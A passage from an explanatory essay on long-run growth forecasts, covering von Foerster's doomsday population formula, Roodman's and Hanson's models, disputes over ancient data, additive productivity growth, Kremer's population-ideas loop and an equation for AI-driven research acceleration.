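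They also thought the forecast required only a small extrapolation, about 4% beyond the last data point. That is true in calendar years, since the forecast extended two millennia of data by only 69 years. But the population had doubled fewer than five times in those two millennia, and the formula required it to double an unlimited number of times in the remaining 69 years. The formula also fails when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

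In a 1961 letter to *Science*, the demographic researcher Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues had taken the paper for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse made a more specific criticism in November 2026, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reported. He argued that the way a model is built limits what it can show. The paper assumed that growth would rise with population, so the data could only determine when the population would become infinite, not whether it would.

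### How the population forecast failed

For decades the formula did better than its critics expected. The table compares it with actual population, taken up to 2000 from Roodman's figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.00 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

At first the formula underestimated world population. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers, *Papers on World Population*, includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts.

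Accounts disagree about when the formula went wrong. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) has it on track through 1973, and MacEachern dates the shortfall from about 1993. The mathematician Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Distinguishing population size from its growth rate resolves most of the disagreement. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his less technical account of his research, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The formula required the rate to keep rising, and around 1974 the actual rate dropped below the required rate of nearly 1.9%. Population was then 13% above the curve, and in Roodman's figures it didn't fall below the curve until between 1993 and 1994.

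Someone who compared only the population totals would therefore have thought the forecast was sound for about twenty years after the process behind it had changed. The errors then grew quickly because the formula was approaching infinity. The forecast was 13% too high by 2000 and more than three times the actual population by 2020. The date passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

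The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper also proposed ending that pattern of growth by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the global birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Nothing in the curve indicated the coming fall, because it was fitted to population totals, which were still above the curve when the birth rate began to drop.

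### A model with random shocks

Von Foerster and colleagues related population directly to the calendar, which treats every departure from the curve as a passing error. But a plague, or a wheel invented a thousand years late, changes the starting point for everything that follows. Roodman, who did his research for Open Philanthropy, therefore predicted each observation from the one before it and allowed for random shocks along the way, using mathematics related to the methods that financiers use to price options. In simplified form, his model is

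growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *δ* is a constant rate of loss or gain that does not depend on size, such as the gradual loss of knowledge. He applied it to GWP, because he thought output a better measure than population of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion.

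The best fit has a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a doubling of the world economy would raise its percentage growth rate by nearly half. A statistical test firmly rejected constant exponential growth. Roodman also used the fitted model to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and the actual series stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ enormously. In a smaller batch of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

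Starting from actual output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, a figure that includes random shocks but assumes the fitted constants are exact. Roodman's simulations also vary the constants, but he notes that they leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, which is the most important uncertainty in a forecast of this kind.

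The most ancient figures are very rough, but when he multiplied or divided the earliest by as much as 2.7, the median only moved to 2043 or 2050. It moved to 2073 with annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, and to 2041 with ten-yearly data going back a million years. The same method gave 2175 for population alone.

Recent data affect the forecast more. The median date was 2031 when Roodman ended his series in 2000 and 2047 when he extended it to 2019, so nineteen more years of data made the date sixteen years later. Together with the expired dates that AI Impacts calculated, this suggests that the forecast date has been moving later almost as fast as time has passed.

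The fitted constants help explain why. At 2019's level of output they imply growth of about 7% a year, but output actually grew by 2.9% that year. Starting the equation at 1960's output and leaving out the shocks gives about $75 trillion for 2019, very close to the true figure. But growth in that calculation rises from about 2% to 7% a year, whereas actual growth fell from an average of about 5% in the 1960s to 3.5% in the 2010s. As with population in the early 1990s, the total was right but the trend in the growth rate was wrong.

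This doesn't prove that output will fall below the curve as population did. Growth could speed up again, and Christiano and Roodman both think AI might cause it to. But people can soon check whether output is following the curve. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, so output would have to grow by an average of about 11% a year from 2019 to stay on it.

### Fitting the model in 1700

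On a suitably scaled graph, Roodman's curve passes so close to the data that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like minor deviations from a longer trend. He ran a back-test to find out whether they really were, or whether they broke with it.

Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from then to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for each later date, fitting the model to all the data before that date. Output in 1870 was again above the 90th percentile of the simulations, even though the model now included the rapid growth before 1820, and so was output in 1913. The last four observations, from 1990 to 2019, were all low compared with the simulations. Roodman's technical paper describes the low run as beginning in 1960.

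If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next. For any three dates picked in advance, the chance that all three percentiles would be above 90 would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from earlier history.

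A forecaster in 1700 would still have gained something from the model. World output had grown by about 13% in the seventeenth century, and at that rate it would have reached only about $460 billion by 1820. A model that allowed for acceleration and large shocks gave the actual result a chance of about one in twenty. That might have persuaded a cautious person to prepare for much faster growth, but the model would not have led them to expect that growth or to identify machinery and coal as its cause.

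Fitting the equation to the full record shows how much the curve's smoothness depends on hindsight. With constants fitted to all the data up to 2019, and starting from output in 1700, the equation gives about $690 billion for 1820 without any shocks. The industrial revolution then looks almost routine, but those constants come partly from data on the revolution itself and the two centuries that followed. A curve can pass smoothly through a break when it is fitted to later data, but this is no evidence that anyone could have used it to predict the break.

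The runs of errors also matter for anyone who uses the curve today. A forecaster in 1913 would have seen three results in a row come in higher than predicted and might reasonably have expected even faster growth, while a forecaster now sees a run of results lower than predicted. Roodman's model treats each shock as independent of the last, so within the model such a run is not evidence that the process has changed.

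### What to make of an infinite forecast

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that an infinity in a model never occurs in nature but is a sign of an approaching change of regime. On this view, the equation describes growth reasonably well under some conditions and fails outside them because a factor that was once negligible becomes important.

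One possible flaw Roodman suggests is that the equation assumes every improvement spreads instantly, in infinitely small steps, whereas real inventions take time to reach other people. Adding delays removes the infinity but still allows output to become extremely large. Another is that the equation ignores the natural resources that production uses up. Roodman simulated an economy in which resources slowly renew themselves and production depletes them. The growing stock of resources brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the take-off then exhausted them and output collapsed. He hopes this outcome is unrealistic, particularly because people in the model cannot change their behaviour as resources run out. But the simulation does show that an economy can follow an accelerating curve for a long time without its output becoming infinite.

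He therefore reads the result as a sign that human development is unstable, and that output may rise or fall far from its present path. Another of his simulations illustrates this with two economies, in each of which technology, capital, population and skills all feed back into one another. Both start with the same number of people, but one has 0.3% less of everything else. The economy that starts with more stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the other declines and never recovers.

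This interpretation is easier to defend than the date, but less useful to a forecaster. A claim that output could soar or collapse is compatible with almost any future except a long period of steady growth, and it doesn't specify how many decades of steady growth would count against it. It also depends on *B* still being above zero. The record since 1960, which has the best data, casts the most doubt on that. Roodman replies that steady growth needs explaining too, since the standard economic models that produce it assume that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. He allows that the last two centuries of steady growth per person in the leading economies could be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a permanent slowdown.

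Roodman's model also has trouble with the distant past. When he fitted it to a million years of data, it gave early humans a 98% chance of never achieving a take-off. We might have been lucky, and if we hadn't been, nobody would be here to fit the model. Roodman considers that possibility, but he also says that the model is surely incomplete and that it may be unrealistic to use the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

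### A hyperbola that begins around 1700

That last doubt also applies to more recent periods. Yakovenko returned to the population record, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found that no single hyperbola fits it. He plotted 1 divided by the population because hyperbolic growth with *B* equal to 1 then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, so any departure is easy to see.

In Yakovenko's account, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently until about 1700. If that pattern had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and the population would not become infinite until 3130. Around 1693 the growth in numbers became about four times as fast, and from then until 2000 the data follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and the large-scale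 use of fossil fuels.

Yakovenko's figures support von Foerster's formula for the last few centuries but undermine it for earlier periods. The date when the formula predicts infinite population comes almost entirely from growth since 1700. Someone with perfect population data up to 1690 would have put that date more than a thousand years too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years. Roodman's back-test on output, which used different data and equations, also found a break at the industrial revolution that the earlier curve did not predict. Robin Hanson goes further and treats the whole record as a series of separate growth modes.

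Yakovenko then made his own forecast. The population has fallen short of the hyperbola since 2000, and he replaced the infinity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The data helped set the peak's height and width, but its date follows from his choice of equation, which puts the maximum exactly when the hyperbola would have reached infinity. HeadTopics reports that the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN's estimate of the current population, 8.3 billion, is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

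## The growth record read as a few distinct eras, and the dispute over the data

Economists often use exponential growth to describe a single period of history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe all of human history as a few such periods joined together. He revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version. Most of his data came from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998), but he used newer population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE.

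In the simpler version of his model, world output is a sum of terms, and each term doubles at its own fixed pace. A fast-growing term can start so small that it has no visible effect for thousands of years. Once it becomes the largest term, the economy grows at roughly its rate.

A plain sum leaves no choice about how abruptly one mode replaces another. Hanson therefore also tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

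output = (old^*a* + new^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near 0 makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
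| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The plain sum needs a term with a doubling time of 58 years that matches no recognised era. Hanson thought this term served only to slow the industrial revolution, and he preferred the CES version, which works without it. In that version, farming replaces hunting quickly (*a* = 2.4), which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry takes over so gradually (*a* = 0.094) that it becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

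The average error was 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Part of this advantage comes from having more adjustable constants, since each version has eight and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Roodman objects that the model, taken literally, implies that the beginnings of farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and needed only time to grow. If the industrial part of the economy had always doubled every 15 years, it would have been worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent in Roman times. The model is easier to defend as a description of when growth sped up than as an explanation of how.

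### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson forecast another transition by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows and how much the economy grows before the new mode arrives.

In the CES version, farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. Hanson took a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy doubled roughly 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era.

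The dates come from counting doublings. Hunting doubled output about nine times, and farming seven to eight times. If industry lasted as many doublings as either, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote this version. He got later dates by counting how often the leading term itself had doubled, instead of how much it had added to total output.

| Version | Sample dates for the next transition | Next doubling time |
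|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
| CES, counting growth in total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| CES, counting growth in the leading term | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The last date in each row relies on the comparison with brains. Hanson gave the hypothetical example of a mode that doubled the economy every 2.3 weeks and became noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years would double the economy twenty times in forty years.

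In May 2000 Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In a later version (Hanson 2000), he asked whether such long-run data could justify the high American share prices of the time. He had also become more cautious about the forecast, writing in the abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time measured in days.

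The evidence fits the weaker wording better. If the two speed-ups in the CES version, to farming and to industry, are independent draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95% range for the next one runs from no speed-up at all to about 39,000 times. That puts the next doubling time anywhere from seven years to an hour and a half. Adding the comparison with brains narrows the range to between half a week and seven weeks. Most of the precision therefore comes from treating the evolution of brains as an earlier stage of economic growth, although Hanson says the two are not directly comparable.

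The choice of version matters just as much. The plain sum splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, which speed up growth by factors of about 15 and 4. If the next step resembled the smaller one, the economy would double in four years, growing by 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive growth. All these calculations assume that there will be another transition.

### How the model has performed

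Hanson back-tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's figures. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it dated industry's takeover to 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates. But the data already included a century of industrial growth, so the test shows only that the model could follow a growth mode that had begun, not that anyone could have used it to foresee industry.

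We can now also check both formulas against growth since Hanson wrote. In the CES formula, industry equals the older part of the economy in 2020, and total growth is then nearly 6% a year and rising. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. The plain sum implies a steady 4.7%, which is also too high but closer. The CES formula, which Hanson preferred, has done worse on both tests, and it is the only one of the two that always gives a doubling time of weeks.

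### How the old figures are made

Nobody measured world output in the distant past, so researchers estimate it by multiplying an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. Their assumptions can create some of the patterns that others later find in the data.

De Long noticed that from 1820 until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with another $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate incomes back to one million BCE. He reprinted the paper with new comments in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), where he wrote that "we can make data up out of thin air" by this kind of inference.

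He had a serious argument for it. European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land, doubled their numbers about every generation. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletons support this, since men in preindustrial farming societies were about 63 inches tall on average, compared with 69 inches both before agriculture and today.

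But part of the acceleration is built into the method. When population growth speeds up, estimated income rises automatically, so output growth speeds up by more than population growth.

De Long then added an allowance for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of current spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in income per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. Roodman left the allowance out because goods had also become better and more varied before 1800. Hanson kept it, which put a break in his data where he was looking for one. Without the allowance, output grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century instead of 37-fold. Even with it, growth in 2019 would be only about 3.6%, too low to fit Hanson's CES forecast.

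Roodman also rejected De Long's way of estimating income, because a relation from a period when people were escaping subsistence may not hold for one when they were stuck there. Roodman's own starting income of $400 a head is an assumption. To fill gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his figures show average income falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose. For the first millennium CE, De Long's method has income per person rising from $404 to $494, while Angus Maddison's estimates, which Roodman uses, have it falling from $467 to $453.

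Population matters more than income here because estimated incomes changed little before 1800. De Long observed that published population estimates agree closely but warned that this does not make them correct. Roodman explained that later researchers often copied or adjusted earlier figures. Many of the early figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked in their 1978 atlas that they occasionally made figures up.

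According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), an ancient historian's blog post, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. The post also argues that McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and chose their numbers accordingly. If so, Hanson's exponential terms fit the old data well partly because the compilers assumed exponential growth too. One database gives an uncertainty of 25% either way for world population in 1700 and 75% for the year 1, so a model that matches such figures to within 2% is also matching some of their errors.

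### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, investigated whether the record shows a long acceleration that began well before the Industrial Revolution. His main target was a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who argued that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the population. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

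The table uses Kremer's population figures, as De Long reprints them, to calculate average doubling times.

| Period | Population (millions) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 570 |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,560 |
| 1000–1700 | 265 to 610 | 580 |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 140 |
| 1900–2000 | 1,625 to 6,272 | 51 |

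Even if these numbers are accurate, growth accelerated mainly around 5000 BCE and after 1700. In the 6,700 years between, it sped up and slowed down without a clear trend.

Garfinkel fitted the equation behind hyperbolic growth to the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent *B*. The data were therefore compatible with a constant growth rate, which corresponds to a *B* of 0. When he gave longer periods more weight, *B* came out above zero, but this depended mainly on the first interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

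Adding the industrial era makes *B* clearly positive, but this does not show that growth accelerated continuously. Garfinkel gave the example of a population that doesn't grow until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. The equation would still give a positive *B*, even though the growth rate changed only once.

The result is also sensitive to single figures. If 170 million people were alive in the year 1, the usual figure, population had doubled about every 1,850 years since 10,000 BCE, and it then doubled every 920 years until 1700. If the true number was 294 million, which is 73% higher and just within the stated uncertainty, growth was equally fast in both periods and the acceleration disappears. An error in the other direction would make the acceleration stronger. Roodman checked the ancient data by raising or lowering the early figures together, which does not test for an error in the figure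 for one important date.

Archaeologists also estimate past populations by radiocarbon-dating remains such as charcoal and bone and counting how many come from each period. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve, and harder still with Hanson's model, in which farming sped up growth about 250-fold. If farming made little difference to growth, the industrial revolution is the only transition left, and a single case can't establish a pattern. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the main datasets, lists this as its most important further question about economic growth: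 whether history contains only this one important transition.

Other radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel examined show sudden bursts of growth, often around when intensive farming began in a region. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data were nearly useless for choosing between the two readings. Paul Christiano, who had extended the accelerating curve, trusted the data even less, because when people change how they live, the remains they leave behind change too.

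### The replies to Garfinkel

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong value of *B*. Kremer's claim requires a *B* of 1, and Garfinkel spends much of his document arguing against that. But any *B* above 0 makes growth accelerate towards infinity, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above 0 was the more important question, and that he had in places confused it with whether *B* is 1. His range for the period before 1700 includes 0 but extends almost to Roodman's estimate, so the early data fit both steady growth and considerable acceleration.

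Roodman also wanted a clearer standard for judging a fit. Any curve will fit if the analyst can dismiss every gap as an error, so the analyst has to specify what the model's errors should look like. Long runs of errors in one direction, like those in his own back-test, suggest a flaw in the model. He accepted that growth might come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

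Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. He argued that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for acceleration but leaves the long-run increase in growth and the better-documented acceleration after 1500. He said that three exponential modes fit that later period badly and need more constants than Roodman's model. He also thought it inconsistent to reject old population figures as guesswork while accepting, on similar guesswork, that history contains a few distinct revolutions.

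Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial economies differ so much that he would be surprised if one equation described both. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants and muscles, and organised research contributed almost nothing to their growth. Christiano thought that a long list of differences made a sudden change harder to explain, since it was unclear why so many things would have changed at once. Garfinkel replied that they apparently did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason.

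This exchange did not settle the dispute. Garfinkel considered a one-off transition at least about as plausible as a noisy acceleration, and suspected that pre-industrial growth was too irregular for either model. He also pointed out that even someone convinced of the episodic view should take the possibility of another speed-up seriously, because growth had already jumped twice, and a forecaster who knew only that would put the chance of at least one more jump above half.

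### Steady growth and additive growth

Data for the last two centuries are much better, and they show little sign of acceleration in the most advanced economies. By Roodman's figures, American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, or about 29-fold in total. Population growth slowed from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so total output growth slowed too.

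Two centuries are only a small part of the growth record. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that 120 years of roughly steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase, because growth has increased greatly before and we do not fully understand why. This is a good reason not to treat the chance as zero, but it gives little idea of how large the chance is.

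The modern record may not even support steady percentage growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Most growth models assume that TFP rises by a roughly constant percentage. The alternative is that it rises by a roughly constant amount:

- exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + *g*)
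- additive: this year's TFP + *b*

If we set American TFP at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That increase was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1% after sixty years, when TFP had reached 2.5. The additive model therefore predicts the slowdown that many economists find puzzling.

Jones and colleagues fitted both models to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict TFP up to 2019. The additive forecast was close, and the exponential one was much too high. They then compared ten-year forecasts from 1890 to 2022, allowing *g* and *b* to drift and initially giving the exponential model a 90% weight. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the period nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model. The additive model also did better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. They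 could not rule out a path that bends upward slightly.

These results concern productivity in individual countries, mostly rich ones, not world output. Output per worker can accelerate even when TFP rises in a straight line, because firms also invest in more machines and buildings. Still, the results weaken the idea that constant percentage growth is the default and that only forecasts of acceleration need justification.

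The additive pattern has also broken before. American TFP began to rise by much larger amounts around 1930, which neither model predicted, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. China had a similar break around 1980. A straight line with occasional changes of slope resembles Hanson's picture in some ways, except that the growth rate falls within each era instead of staying constant.

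### Forecasts for this century

The table shows what each reading implies if its pattern continues. The multiples cover the 75 years from 2025 to 2100.

| Reading | What stays the same | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerating curve (Roodman) | How growth responds to size | Infinite output around 2047, in practice a huge rise or a collapse |
| Growth modes with another transition (Hanson) | The size and spacing of transitions | A new doubling time of between about a week and four years, most often from the 2030s to the 2070s |
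| Growth modes with no further transition | Industry's 15-year doubling time | Output grows 32-fold |
| Steady growth at the frontier | Growth of income per person in leading economies | World growth of 2.5% a year or less, so output grows at most about 6-fold |
| Additive growth (Jones and colleagues) | The yearly increase in productivity | American TFP grows 1.6-fold, and its growth rate falls to about 0.5% a year |

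Whether another transition occurs matters far more for this century than whether growth is additive or exponential. If American TFP kept growing at its present rate of a little under 0.9% a year, it would grow 1.9-fold by 2100, compared with 1.6-fold if growth were additive.

Holden Karnofsky used Roodman's curve to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he says that if the curve were wrong and history consisted of separate growth modes, his argument would be somewhat weaker but his conclusions would still be about right, because Hanson's extrapolation also leads to a dramatic acceleration this century. He calls that extrapolation a best guess, since there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

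Hanson's and Roodman's conclusions are less independent than their agreement suggests, because they used much of the same data and both assumed that whatever sped up growth in the past could do so again. If the industrial revolution was a single event with its own causes, neither extrapolation follows. The forecast then depends on whether something new, such as machines that can do most human work, would have a comparable effect.

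## Forecasting from the causes of growth instead of the curve

To predict how machines that do human work would affect growth, a forecaster needs some account of why growth sped up before, because a cause can keep working in the same way after the curve it once produced changes shape. Many economists start their explanation of long-run growth from *nonrivalry*, the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. For example, once someone has invented the plough, every farmer can use the idea, though each still needs a plough.

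### People, ideas, output and more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined nonrivalry with Thomas Malthus's view that the available technology limits population. Together they make a loop:

1. Each person has some chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions.
2. Everyone can use each invention, so output rises.
3. The extra output supports more people, until income per person has fallen back to its old level.
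4. The larger population invents things faster still.

If each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to that size. Population keeps pace with technology in step 3, so its growth rate must also be proportional to its size. This is the hyperbolic equation with a *B* of 1. Kremer derived it from causes, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed a similar equation. In Kremer's data, from one million BCE to 1990, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

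Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient population figures applies to that result, but Kremer's second test depends on those figures much less. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Almost no ideas passed between these regions until about 1500. If people were spread evenly over the land at the start, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have developed technology faster.

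| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but were behind the Old World. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

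Those odds are stronger evidence against pure chance than against other explanations. A larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates, which would favour the same regions. The model's numbers are also only roughly right, since it puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of Kremer's own figure. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but is weak evidence for the exact strength of the effect.

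### How smaller families broke the loop

In a fuller version of his model, Kremer allowed for the time a population takes to grow. People can only have children so fast, so technology eventually outpaces population and income per person rises. Higher incomes speed up population growth in poor societies, but in rich ones they lead to smaller families, perhaps because parents' time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. The loop's third step therefore stops working once the loop has made people rich enough.

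In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson dates this break to about 1880. After that, higher output no longer led to more people, and within a few decades growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% per person a year. One mechanism explains both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed. It also implies that growth will slow as populations and the number of researchers stop growing, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible as well.

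This account would have been useful in 1960. Anyone who knew that the population curve depended on births rising with output could have noticed that families in the richest countries were smaller than in the nineteenth century, despite much higher incomes. The postwar baby boom would have made this pattern harder to see. But Kremer published in 1993, after world population growth had been slowing for about 25 years, so he fitted his explanation to a break that had already happened. Some rival explanations treat institutions as the more basic cause of growth.

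AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If AI systems could do people's work, in research as well as production, output could pay for more of them, much as it once fed more people. Those systems would then produce more ideas, which would raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain why this would set AI apart from earlier inventions. Labour is a main input to production, but people can't make more of it by investing, as they can with machines or power stations. AI that could replace workers would remove that limit.

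### The research equation

The usual way to model this loop is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord analyses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026):

dA/dt = *δ* × L^*λ* × A^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises in a year.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* is how productive each researcher is.
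- *λ* measures how well researchers work side by side. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

With human researchers, *L* does not depend directly on *A*. The growth rate of technology then settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if *λ* is 0.8, *β* is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 2.5% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress gradually slows.

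Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let *C* be the amount of computing power and let *A* measure how efficiently AI software uses it, so that the number of AI researchers is L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = *δ* × C^*λ* × A^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Technology now appears on the right-hand side partly because it supplies its own researchers. With *C* fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(*λ* − *β*), so it rises over time only if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the gain from more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows one case with *λ* above *β* and one with *λ* below it, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

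| Doublings of efficiency | Years needed if *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 | Years needed if *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 101 |
| No limit | 5.3 | never |

In the first case the exponent on *A* is 1.3, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. In the second it is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer. The second process takes about twice as long as the first to complete five doublings, and about twenty times as long to complete twenty.

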